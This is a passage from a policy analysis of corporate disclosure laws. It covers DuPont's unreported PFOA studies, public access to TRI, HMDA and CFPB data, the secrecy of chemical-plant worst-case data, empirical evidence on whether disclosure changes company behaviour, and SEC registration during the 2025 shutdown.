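Monitors can help expose a wrong figure, but they are little help when a company withholds a whole study. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act addresses this by requiring any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty lasts until the company reports the information or knows that EPA already has it. As with materiality, the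 company is the first to judge whether the information meets the standard.

DuPont had used PFOA since 1951 at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia, in connection with Teflon products. The chemical stays in human blood for years. These are the main events in EPA's memorandum on the settlement:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **1981** | DuPont studies pregnant workers and their babies and obtains evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. It does not tell EPA. |
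| **1987 to 1991** | DuPont finds repeatedly that tap water near the plant contains more PFOA than its own guideline of 1 part per billion. It does not report this either. |
| **1997** | EPA asks DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under a waste permit. DuPont's reply leaves out the 1981 data. |
| **March 2001** | Robert Bilott, a lawyer in a class action over the drinking water, sends EPA copies of DuPont's documents. |
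| **July 2004** | EPA files its first complaint. |
| **December 2005** | EPA and DuPont announce a settlement. |

Until Bilott's letter, EPA had only animal data on whether PFOA could pass from mother to fetus, although DuPont had held human evidence for nearly 20 years. EPA learned of that evidence because a court case had forced DuPont to hand over its files, not through an inspection or routine check. After EPA filed its complaint, Bilott also sent it blood tests from 12 people who lived near the plant. They had between 15.7 and 128 parts per billion of PFOA, compared with a US average of about 5. DuPont then gave EPA 41 boxes of documents, in which officials found three rat studies of related chemicals that they thought DuPont should have reported.

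EPA's penalty policy allowed the legal maximum for every day that a company withheld information of this importance. For the 1981 data, that was $25,000 a day until January 1997 and $27,500 a day afterwards, or $183.8 million over 7,204 days. DuPont instead settled all eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e), by paying $10.25 million and agreeing to spend another $6.25 million on research and school science projects.

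EPA had several reasons to settle. DuPont was ready to argue that it had already submitted similar results from animals and that the human data merely confirmed them. If a judge agreed that the missing data had not directly disrupted EPA's work, the policy would have divided the $183.8 million by 30, leaving about $6.1 million. If the judge applied a five-year limit on penalties, the maximum would have been about $16.6 million. The charge about tap water was weaker still, because in the 1990s EPA had offered companies a way to settle old reporting failures, on terms so unclear that the judge had trouble understanding them.

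DuPont settled without admitting liability, according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*. EPA's enforcement chief called it by far the largest civil administrative penalty in the agency's history. But DuPont earned about $2 billion in 2005, so the penalty equalled roughly two days' profit. A company comparing that sum with the cost of cleaning up water or replacing a valuable chemical might well have decided to stay silent.

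The case did have some effect. EPA said that companies submitted significantly more section 8(e) reports after it filed the complaint, and that information from the settlement contributed to later orders on drinking water near the plant. DuPont later paid another $3.3 million to settle a case over its failure to report possible health risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

### What the public can read

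The SEC publishes nearly everything in listed companies' periodic and current reports. Its online database, EDGAR, usually makes a report available for free within minutes, and readers can search the full text of filings back to 2001. Until the mid-1990s, most investors had to visit an SEC reading room or pay a commercial service for copies. Carl Malamud, a campaigner for public access to government records, then put filings on the internet for free, and the SEC took over the service in 1995.

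EPA must publish the Toxics Release Inventory, as the Government Accountability Office notes in *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*. The inventory lists data by site, so a family can look up a nearby factory and see how many pounds of each chemical it reported. A county total would be much less useful to them.

Mortgage data are harder to publish because they describe private people's finances. HMDA records contain no names, but county land records do, along with the date and size of each mortgage. Someone who matched the two could learn a neighbour's income. The CFPB therefore edits the data first. For an invented borrower, the changes look like this:

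| | What the lender reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| **Address** | 12 Elm Street | The census tract |
| **Date of the decision** | 14 May 2025 | 2025 |
| **Loan amount** | $233,600 | $235,000 |
| **Age** | 37 | 35 to 44 |
| **Debt payments as a share of income** | 27% | 20% to just under 30% |
| **Credit score** | 702 | Nothing |

The missing credit score limits what outsiders can prove. If researchers show that a bank refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar incomes, the bank can reply that credit scores explain the gap. Officials can test that claim against the unedited file, which the researchers cannot see.

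The CFPB also publishes complaints from customers, which may reveal problems that companies leave out of their own reports. It forwards each complaint to the company, and its database, opened in 2012, was designed to show the complaint once the company confirms that it has done business with the customer, or after 15 days. In 2015 the CFPB began publishing customers' own descriptions of what happened, with their consent and with personal details removed. It does not verify the facts, and large banks naturally attract more complaints than small ones. Banks have objected on both grounds. Even so, a sudden run of similar complaints about one lender gives officials and journalists a reason to investigate.

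### Trade secrets and bank examinations

Companies can ask agencies to keep business secrets out of the public record. A factory reporting to the TRI may replace a chemical's name with a general class if it can show, among other things, that competitors don't know which chemical it uses and couldn't easily work it out. EPA still receives the real name, and the public still sees the quantity.

A hidden name matters more in a study of health effects, because a reader of the public file can learn that a chemical may be dangerous but not whether it is in their carpet. According to EPA, DuPont claimed that the names of the chemicals in its three unreported rat studies were confidential. In 2016 Congress made companies justify most such claims under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and protection now generally lapses after ten years unless the company renews it.

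Anyone can request an unpublished agency document under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. To decide whether information was confidential, courts for decades usually asked whether its release would probably substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it.

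The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. The majority held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is essential. Three justices would still have required that disclosure cause genuine harm.

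The decision makes it easier to keep a safety report secret. Suppose a manufacturer tells an agency in confidence that its product has a fault. Under the old test, a journalist could argue for the report's release by saying that publication would embarrass the company but not help its rivals. That argument is now weaker. A 2016 amendment still requires agencies to foresee some harm to an interest that the exemption protects before they withhold information, but judges have disagreed about what this means for business information. Congress can avoid the dispute by ordering publication in the statute, as it did for the TRI. State legislators who write reporting laws for AI developers face a similar choice under their own public records laws.

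Bank examinations are even more secret. Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the CFPB and other agencies read internal files, question managers and write a report that even the bank is not allowed to publish. Regulators argue that managers speak more frankly in private and that news of a bad rating could start a run on the bank.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed a drawback of this secrecy. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The public had not seen them. Publishing the warnings might have forced managers to fix the problems sooner, but it might also have started the run earlier.

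### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

Some information about a hazard is useful to both neighbours and attackers because it shows how many people could be harmed. The Clean Air Act requires plants that hold large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals to file a risk management plan with EPA. The plan covers past accidents and safety measures, and estimates how far a toxic cloud could travel in a worst-case accident and how many people live within that distance. The estimate can help neighbours press a plant to store less chlorine, but it can also help a terrorist choose a target.

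EPA designed the plans for publication on the internet. The FBI and other agencies objected that people anywhere in the world could then search anonymously for targets. EPA left the worst-case sections off its website, but anyone could still have requested them in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1999 Congress exempted those sections from such requests for at least a year through the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). The Act gave the President one year to weigh the risk of attacks against the accidents that publicity might prevent, and to write permanent rules.

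The President gave the job to the Department of Justice and EPA. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), they concluded that publishing the worst-case data would probably lead to significantly fewer and less severe accidents, but that putting all of it online would increase the risk of an attack. They had too little data to estimate how many lives were at stake on either side. They decided against full publication because a deliberate release could do much more damage than an accidental one. They also expected attackers to be able to use the data immediately, while public pressure on plants would take time to work.

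Their rule left the less sensitive material online, including descriptions of safety systems. It also created a website where people could enter an address and learn whether an accident at a plant might reach it. Government officials could obtain the full data for their work, but faced criminal penalties if they wilfully released it.

The rule also created a level of access between these two, through at least 50 supervised reading rooms in federal buildings. Visitors must show photo identification, sign a register and certify that they have not exceeded a monthly limit. They can then read paper copies of the worst-case data for up to ten plants anywhere in the country, as well as for plants that could affect the area where they live or work. They may take notes but may not photocopy or remove the pages.

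The agencies had a reason for each restriction. They thought criminals would avoid showing identification, and that handwritten notes would be slow to compile into a national database and less credible than official documents. They set the limit at ten because a map of the plants showed that 82% of counties with any plants had ten or fewer.

Some critics thought the rule too loose, because visitors could still post their notes online, and suggested a limit of ten plants a year instead of ten a month. Others thought it too restrictive. They said that the rooms would be too far away for many people, especially those on low incomes, and that nobody could compare plants across the country ten at a time. They pointed out that the agencies' own study had found that people use information more when it is easy to get.

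One critic argued that, by the same logic, baseball schedules and stadium seating capacities were just as dangerous. The agencies replied that attackers could turn a chemical plant itself into a weapon of mass destruction, and that the worst-case data showed which areas and buildings a release would affect. Another critic said the government was neglecting real accidents out of fear of attacks that had never succeeded in the United States. The agencies replied that police had recently stopped two plots.

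Several people asked the government to make up for the secrecy by requiring plants to hold smaller stocks or improve their security. The agencies said that Congress had told them to regulate only the distribution of information. They were right about the law, but the secrecy weakened one reason for plants to become safer, and the government did not replace it with another.

Hardly anyone uses the reading rooms. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* reports 36 visits to the 55 rooms between 2022 and 2024, or 12 a year. None of the state and local agencies that EPA contacted for an earlier review had recorded a visit to their own rooms. EPA thought an outside website had made most visits unnecessary. But one would also expect few visits when a visitor may have to book three days ahead and travel to a federal building during working hours.

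The dispute has since moved to the parts of the plans that the 1999 law did not restrict. In April 2025, EPA took down an online tool that mapped nearly 12,000 hazardous sites after the American Chemistry Council and other industry groups asked it to, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*.

In February 2026, EPA proposed writing a more limited tool into its rules (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*). The tool would have no map, and people could search only by county or plant name, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). Plants would also no longer have to give the public chemical hazard information on request. EPA expected to issue a final rule in late 2026, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026).

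The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research group, argued that too much transparency could help terrorists and hostile states decide which infrastructure to attack. Chernila and Pacenza (2026) replied in *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, on behalf of a group that campaigns for public access to environmental data. They quoted EPA's admission that it was "not aware of any new data" linking publication to more crime or deliberate releases. They also cited a study that found no terrorist attack on North American process plants since the 1970s. They calculated from EPA's figures that the duty to share information cost an average of $1,112 per plant each year.

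The lack of attacks doesn't settle the argument, because it could mean either that the restrictions worked or that terrorists were never very interested in chemical plants. EPA recorded 81 accidents at registered plants in 2023, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate how many attacks a public map would cause.

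## Whether published reports change what companies do

Legislators usually hope that a reporting law will make companies behave better, but the law only requires them to report. A factory that reports a million pounds of toxic releases has complied, even if it reports another million the next year. If it cuts its releases instead, the usual explanation is that somebody reacted to the report, or that managers feared somebody would.

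### From report to response

Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, argued that disclosure works only if a chain of events follows the report. Readers have to understand the information and act on it. The company then has to notice what they did and respond in the way lawmakers wanted. The same four researchers had described this chain two years earlier in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), which reviewed eight American disclosure systems. Their examples show how it can break at each step:

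| What has to happen | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| **The report is accurate** | Researchers checked 150 safety data sheets for workplace chemicals on four points. Only 11% were accurate on all four. |
| **Readers understand it** | Workers understood about 60% of the information in such sheets. |
| **Readers act on it** | Few patients knew about published ratings of hospitals and surgeons, or used them to choose one. |
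| **The company notices** | A cereal maker may blame falling sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers really want less sugar. |
| **The company responds as intended** | Newspapers ranked the "worst polluters" by pounds released, so factories had a reason to cut the heaviest chemicals rather than the most dangerous ones. |

If each of these five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The real probabilities are unknown, but a law with no serious flaw at any one step can still fail more often than it works.

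Weil and colleagues thought the most important condition was that the information become part of the everyday decisions of both readers and companies. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades seemed to meet it. From the late 1990s, restaurants had to display their hygiene inspection grade, an A, B or C, in the window, where customers see it as they choose where to eat. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hygiene scores rose by 5.3%. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-related illness also fell.

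The last of these results has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined it with better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state just before the grades began. Illness then also fell in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. The grades may therefore have changed where people ate and how restaurants scored without preventing much illness. Fung and colleagues draw the same distinction for disclosure laws in general, saying that a law has effects if it changes anyone's choices but is effective only if those changes serve its purpose.

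### Who does the reading

Most people affected by a company will never read its reports, which is sensible for each of them. Reading an annual report carefully might take a day, and most small shareholders own too few shares to make that worthwhile. An analyst can read it once and publish a recommendation. When large investors buy or sell in response, the share price moves, so even shareholders who read nothing trade at a price that reflects some of the information.

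These intermediaries often have more power as well as more time. A bank that dislikes a borrower's accounts can charge more interest or refuse to lend. Community groups that studied mortgage data had little power over banks by themselves, but regulators consider a bank's local lending record when it asks to merge with another bank. A group that could show a poor lending record in Black neighbourhoods could therefore threaten a merger worth far more to the bank than the disputed loans.

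Intermediaries have their own aims, however. Fung and colleagues point out that an environmental group may exaggerate a risk to attract members, and that some community groups used pending mergers to negotiate good deals for themselves. Journalists need a simple ranking, so they came to use pounds of chemicals as a measure of danger.

Sometimes the people who use published reports are not the ones expected to read them. Home buyers rarely looked up toxic releases, and estate agents did not display them. Members of Congress and federal officials used the data because they had wanted stricter rules on toxic chemicals for years and lacked the figures to argue for them. Managers may also act before the reports are published. Some manufacturers promised large cuts nearly a year before the first toxic release data came out. Monsanto, for example, pledged in 1988 to cut its toxic air emissions by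 90%.

A duty to report can also lead directors to reconsider a practice, even if few plan to change it. In 2010 the SEC began requiring companies to explain why they combined or separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC, 10% of directors said the rule had made their board reconsider the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Do disclosure rules actually work* (2010). Only 1% planned to separate the jobs soon, and another 2% planned to do so when they next appointed a chief executive.

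### Toxic releases, share prices and house prices

EPA published the first Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) data in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, tested whether the figures were news to investors. He used an event study, which compares a share's return on a given day with the return expected from the movement of the whole market. If a share falls by 1% on a day when it was expected to rise by 0.5%, its abnormal return is −1.5%. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication. Those whose pollution the press had covered lost $6.2 million.

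For a company worth $2 billion, $4.1 million is about 0.2% of its value, less than many shares move on an ordinary day. The result also depends largely on a single date. Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998) found no significant loss in 1989, but did find losses on the day after publication in each year from 1990 to 1994. *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century* (Massier and Römer, 2012) found that listed companies' shares in Germany also lost value after the publication of a European emissions register.

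A lower share price reduces pollution only if managers respond to it. Konar and Cohen (1997) therefore followed the 40 companies with the largest abnormal losses. Of these, 32 cut their toxic releases relative to revenue. The average cut was 1.84 pounds per $1,000 of revenue, compared with 0.17 pounds for other companies in the same industries. Part of this may be chance, because a company that reports an unusually bad year will often do better the next year however investors react. But the 40 also improved more than the 40 largest polluters, a group that included only 11 of them, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

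If neighbours cared about the figures, houses near the dirtiest plants should lose value. Bui and Mayer (2003), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, looked for this effect in 247 Massachusetts ZIP codes. They compared price changes in areas with large and small reported releases, using price indexes based on repeat sales of the same houses to avoid mistaking a change in the mix of houses sold for a change in their value.

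The first reports had no significant effect on house prices, and later reductions in releases had almost none. The estimates rule out, with 95% confidence, that a large fall in releases raised prices by more than 0.5%, or $1,000 on a $200,000 house. The result was the same in towns where many people read newspapers. Houses near polluting plants were cheaper, but their prices did not change as releases changed, so other features of these neighbourhoods probably explain the difference. A simpler study that looked only at this price gap would have reached the opposite conclusion.

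A ZIP code is a large area, and Bui and Mayer acknowledged that a study of the streets nearest each plant might find a larger effect. Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari (2002) found that house prices within a mile of a plant rose after publication, perhaps because residents had feared worse. Later data may also have been more informative. EPA added several heavily polluting industries to the TRI in 1998 and published their first figures in 2000 (Moulton, Sanders and Wentland). In an earlier paper, Sanders concluded that additional TRI data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution.

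### Why the fall in toxic releases proves little

Total releases reported to the TRI fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999. Supporters of the TRI often cite this fall, and President Clinton credited public information with giving companies a strong incentive to pollute less. But the total alone doesn't show what caused the fall. Nobody systematically tracked releases before 1987, so it is unclear whether they were already falling. There is also no obvious comparison group, because every large manufacturing plant in the country had to start reporting at once.

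Several other causes could produce the same decline. Massachusetts lost almost a third of its manufacturing jobs between 1988 and 1992, and closed factories release nothing. Bui and Mayer also suggest that companies may have overestimated their releases at first, because they were still learning how to calculate them or wanted to show impressive progress later. Fung and colleagues add that some plants changed only their accounting, while others switched to unlisted chemicals that were not necessarily safer.

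Overestimates in early reports and falling production can easily account for most of an apparent improvement. A plant that reports releasing 100,000 pounds in its first year and 60,000 a few years later seems to have cut its releases by 40%. But if the first estimate was 20% too high, the plant really released about 83,300 pounds that year. If it then lost a quarter of its orders, the same equipment would release 62,500 pounds. Cleaner production would account for only the remaining 2,500 pounds, or 3% of the actual first-year release.

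The decline also slowed, from about 7% a year in the first five years to 2% a year in the next five. This could have happened because companies made the cheapest cuts first under public pressure, or because they corrected their early overestimates. De Marchi and Hamilton's comparison with air monitors gives another reason to doubt the reported figures. The TRI may well have reduced pollution, but measuring by how much would require a comparison with similar plants that did not have to report.

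### Drinking water and mine safety

A drinking water law came closer to providing such a comparison. Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to send or show their customers an annual report listing contaminants and any violations of federal standards in the previous year. Suppliers to at least 10,000 people must mail it, while smaller ones can use cheaper methods. Bennear and Olmstead summarised their 2008 study of 517 Massachusetts systems in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*. Before the rule, large suppliers violated a standard about once every two years. Having to mail reports reduced their total violations by 30 to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57%.

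Large suppliers might have improved anyway because they have more staff and money than small ones, and the suppliers in the earlier study were all in one state. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis with 46,900 suppliers across the country from 1990 to 2001. They matched each supplier that had just come under a stricter publication duty with one below the threshold that had the same type of ownership and water source, was in the same region and had a similar record of violations.

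The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppliers to more than 500 people had to publish their report, for example in a local newspaper, while smaller ones only had to provide it on request. After the rule, yearly health violations per supplier fell by 0.023 among the larger suppliers and rose by about 0.016 among the smaller ones. Assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same path, the rule seems to have reduced yearly violations by 0.039 per larger supplier, or 31% of their earlier average of 0.127. With further controls, the estimate was about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least the four years studied.

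Nationally, having to publish the report made more difference than mailing it or posting it online. The size of the effect did not depend on customers' income, race, education or politics. If angry customers had caused the improvement, one would expect a larger effect in communities that complain more effectively. Customers could rarely switch suppliers, because nearly every supplier has a local monopoly. In their earlier study, Bennear and Olmstead thought political pressure was the most likely cause. With the national data, Baker and colleagues leaned towards the view that suppliers had learned from preparing the reports and improved their procedures, but they could not test this directly.

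The study's main weakness is its record of violations. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported 76% of health violations to EPA. Missing violations would distort the result if the share missing changed differently for large and small suppliers after the rule. Suppliers can also avoid finding a violation by choosing when and where to sample, and an earlier study detected this in Massachusetts. Checking for it nationally would have meant collecting paper files on every supplier. Baker and colleagues did rule out one tactic, adding more disinfectant to kill bacteria while exceeding the limits on the chemicals that disinfection creates.

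The evidence on mines is more surprising because the reports repeated information that was already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration has published each mine's violations and injuries on its website since 2000. In 2010, after an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch in West Virginia, Congress required companies that file reports with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in those reports, and to file a Form 8-K if an inspector finds an imminent danger.

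*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by companies that file with the SEC with mines whose owners do not. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% relative to the comparison group, and injuries fell by 13%. Coal miners also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

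Companies' shares fell by an average of 0.41% around the filing of a Form 8-K reporting an imminent danger at a mine, and mutual funds sold some of their holdings. Funds that promised socially responsible investment sold the most. The same kind of warning had a smaller effect when it appeared only on the government's website. Christensen and colleagues suggest that the filings combined the records of individual mines and put them in front of people who could punish the owner, who could no longer easily claim ignorance.

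The disaster that led to the law could also have caused the improvement. Upper Big Branch belonged to a listed company, so public anger and extra attention from inspectors may have fallen more heavily on other listed companies. The researchers found that after two fatal accidents in 2006 led to a safety law covering all mines, mines owned by listed and unlisted companies reacted alike. That is reassuring but not conclusive, since the 2010 accident at Upper Big Branch was much deadlier and the political response was different.

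### Greenhouse gases

Studies of the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program found effects of a similar size. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) compared power plants that had to report with plants below the threshold of 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Plants in the programme cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 7%, and those owned by listed companies cut them by more. But companies that owned both kinds of plant shifted some emissions to the plants that didn't have to report, so the overall reduction was smaller than the published figures suggest. Natural gas was also becoming cheaper in these years, which may explain part of the difference, because owners of large coal plants had more to gain from switching to gas.

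Tomar (2023) looked at industrial sites more widely and found that emissions fell by 7.9% after the sites' emissions data were published. He attributed much of this to managers comparing their own plants with those of competitors. Before the programme, an engineer at a cement works might not have known that similar works produced less carbon dioxide per ton, and confidential reports to EPA would not have made that comparison possible.

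### Investors and borrowers

The economist George Stigler (1964) asked whether investors did better after Congress passed the securities disclosure laws of the 1930s, a question hardly anyone had tried to measure. He compared new shares sold from 1923 to 1928 with new shares sold from 1949 to 1955 and found no important improvement in their quality. But a depression and a world war separated the two periods, and different kinds of companies were selling shares, which makes it hard to isolate the laws' effect.

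George Benston (1973) compared two groups of companies on the New York Stock Exchange. About 62% of those he studied had already published their sales before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and the Act forced the rest to do so. If the information was valuable, the second group's shares should have reacted more, but Benston found no measurable effect on prices or risk. A weakness of the comparison is that companies that didn't publish their sales often published other figures, such as profits, so the Act may have given investors little new information about either group.

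Carol Simon (1989) found that average returns on new shares on regional exchanges did not change after disclosure became compulsory. But individual returns varied much less, so investors had fewer unexpected heavy losses.

*The Value of Knowing* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen, 2006) studied a later change, in 1964, when Congress extended the reporting duties to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange. Many of these had disclosed far less than listed companies. The study compared them with listed companies of similar size and value, which the law did not affect. The shares of the most affected companies did better by 11.5 to 22.1% between the law's first proposal and the date it took effect, and by about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply.

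The first of these periods was long enough for other events to favour small companies, which may explain why the estimates vary so widely. Some of the gain may also have been a transfer from insiders who could no longer exploit outside shareholders. Manne (2007) complained that much of the writing on securities disclosure neglects its costs. Share prices do reflect a company's own filing costs, because shareholders pay them, but they don't reflect the SEC's budget or the cost to companies that stayed private to avoid the rules.

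These findings can be reconciled, because a new reporting duty adds most where companies had published little before. Companies on the New York exchange already published a good deal before 1934, while investors in over-the-counter shares knew much less before 1964.

Evidence on mortgage lenders is weaker. Fung and colleagues rated the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) as highly effective, and loans to Black home buyers did rise by 94% between 1993 and 2000, but a growing economy and low interest rates may have contributed. Bostic and Surette (2001) found that changes in families' circumstances could not explain the increase in minority home ownership. However, they could not separate HMDA's effect from that of other fair-lending laws, and most of the growth came from lenders not covered by the Community Reinvestment Act. The subprime crisis later showed that more loans are not always a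 benefit.

Mergers provide the clearest sign that banks responded to readers who had power over them. Bostic and colleagues (2002) found that banks at the 75th percentile for lending to people on low and moderate incomes were 0.8 percentage points more likely to buy another bank the following year than banks at the 25th percentile. Banks apparently improved their lending records before seeking approval to merge, although banks that plan to expand may simply lend more to everyone.

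*Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, by Dou and Roh, uses the CFPB's complaint database to examine the effects of publishing complaints. After mortgage complaints became public, banks with more complaints lost more applications, especially where borrowers were financially sophisticated and had other lenders to choose from. This shows that borrowers reacted to the disclosures, which gives banks a reason to improve. It is less clear that borrowers without those advantages benefited.

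### The case that disclosure usually fails

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think legislators should stop relying on mandated disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they mainly criticize documents such as mortgage papers, medical consent forms and privacy policies, which ordinary people receive when they face an unfamiliar decision. For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and people have to read, understand and use it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that all three groups usually fall short.

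Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that shorter, clearer forms, which many reformers propose, would help much. A mortgage is complicated, and a simple form must leave out things that matter to some borrowers. Even a perfect form would be one of many that a person receives that week, and most people would rather not become experts in loans, surgery and data protection. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think legislators keep adding disclosures anyway because disclosures cost the government little and offend almost nobody.

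Evidence on whether people read disclosures supports the critics. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), who support disclosure, examined 18 policies in *Full Disclosure* and conceded that such policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". The safety data sheets and the flat house prices in Massachusetts also fit the critique.

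The drinking-water reports go to ordinary households, describe unfamiliar chemicals and arrive once a year with the bills. Most people probably throw them away, yet violations fell by about a third. Mine safety also improved, but not because miners or shoppers studied SEC filings. Ben-Shahar and Schneider seem to be right that ordinary readers tend to ignore disclosures, but a company may respond to a few professional readers, to a competitor's figures or to the embarrassment of putting its own failures in writing. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a privacy policy than against a public record of a company's conduct.

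Critics of disclosure could fairly reply that researchers prefer to study laws with measurable results, and journals prefer to publish findings of an effect. Nobody has drawn a random sample of disclosure laws. Fung and colleagues rated three of their eight systems highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective, but they had picked mature, well-studied systems. Two of the three top ratings, for restaurants and mortgages, now look generous. Whether disclosure "usually" fails depends on whether one counts thousands of consumer forms or a few dozen public databases.

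### Conditions for success

The better results came mostly from industries that were already subject to legal limits and inspections. Readers of the reports on water suppliers and mines could therefore see whether a company had broken an enforceable rule. Bui and Mayer warn against applying results from the TRI to a setting with no limits on emissions. Greenhouse gases are a partial exception, since most sites faced no federal limit on them, though many managers expected one.

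Companies must also be able to afford to improve, and reducing harm has to be the easiest way to improve the published figure. Mine owners accepted somewhat lower productivity. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart operations, surgeons could improve their records without improving their surgery by operating on healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that operations did shift towards such patients. Regulators can adjust the death rate for how ill the patients were, but surgeons often know more about a patient than the formula includes.

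The remaining condition is that there is enough time to act on what is disclosed. Readers can react only to something that has already happened, so disclosure suits harms that recur and that a company can correct. A family that drinks water with slightly too much of a contaminant for a year is usually better off if the supplier fixes the problem the next year. By contrast, a 1988 law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. According to Fung and colleagues, the notice rarely changed an employer's decision and gave workers only modest help in finding new jobs, because it came too late to save the plant and left little time to look for other work.

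Reports can still help prevent irreversible harm if they cover its early signs. A mine explosion kills people before investors can respond, but inspectors may have cited the mine many times beforehand for faulty ventilation or loose coal dust. Investors who see those citations can put pressure on the owner before anyone dies. This depends on knowing which warnings to look for. Mine inspectors can learn from more than a century of accidents, whereas regulators of a new technology may have to decide what companies should report before the first serious accident.

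## How pre-approval works, from application to decision

Instead of waiting for reports of harm, a government can require a company to hold off while officials review its plans. Four American reviews do this in very different ways. The SEC reviews share offerings, the EPA reviews new industrial chemicals and, under a separate law, pesticides, and the FDA reviews drugs. Comparing them requires knowing what the company submits, who pays for the evidence, what legal test officials apply, how long they have, what happens if they do not respond, and what the company must do after approval.

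### Share offerings

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the SEC. It contains audited accounts, a description of the business and its risks, and a plan for spending the money. The company pays the auditors and lawyers who prepare it, and pays the SEC a fee that depends on the size of the offering.

SEC staff check whether the document misstates or leaves out anything material. They don't judge whether the shares are worth buying, so a company that has never made a profit can go ahead if it says so plainly. As with annual reports, the staff send the company their questions in a comment letter, which usually arrives about four weeks after the filing. They might ask a software company how it counts "active users", or why it calls itself the market leader. Several rounds of questions and amendments may follow before the staff are satisfied.

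The law does not, however, require the company to satisfy the SEC staff. Under section 8(a) of the Securities Act, a registration statement takes effect 20 days after filing unless the SEC intervenes. A company could leave the comment letter unanswered and start selling on the twentieth day, but hardly any do. Instead, companies routinely include a "delaying amendment", a standard sentence that postpones the effective date until the staff declare the statement effective.

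Companies give up this right mainly because of the price. Manatt's *SEC Issues Interim Guidance as Shutdown Continues* explains that a company relying on the 20-day rule must normally state its share price in the filing. If it chooses $20 and the market falls by 10% the following week, investors will no longer pay $20, but amending the filing to lower the price restarts the 20 days, according to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Updates Guidance to Enable IPOs During Government Shutdown*. The SEC's Rule 430A lets companies fill in the price at the last moment, but normally only if the staff have declared the statement effective. The SEC can also stop an offering if it finds a material falsehood. These rules help explain how the 20-day wait came to work almost like pre-approval.

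### The 2025 shutdown

The federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, and most SEC staff stopped work. The SEC issued no comment letters and could not declare registration statements effective. Large, established companies that qualify as "well-known seasoned issuers" could carry on because their filings take effect immediately (Dorsey, 2025), but companies hoping to go public had to wait.

Fenwick's *SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown* (2025) reports that on 9 October the SEC changed its position and said it would not recommend enforcement against companies that used the 20-day rule and left out the price. They could now file with a price range and add the final price after the statement took effect. A company that filed on Friday 10 October without a delaying amendment could sell its shares from Thursday 30 October, even if nobody at the SEC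 had read the document. If it corrected an error on 21 October, it had to wait until 10 November. Navan, which sells software for business travel, went public this way on 30 October, and its shares fell by a fifth on the first day.

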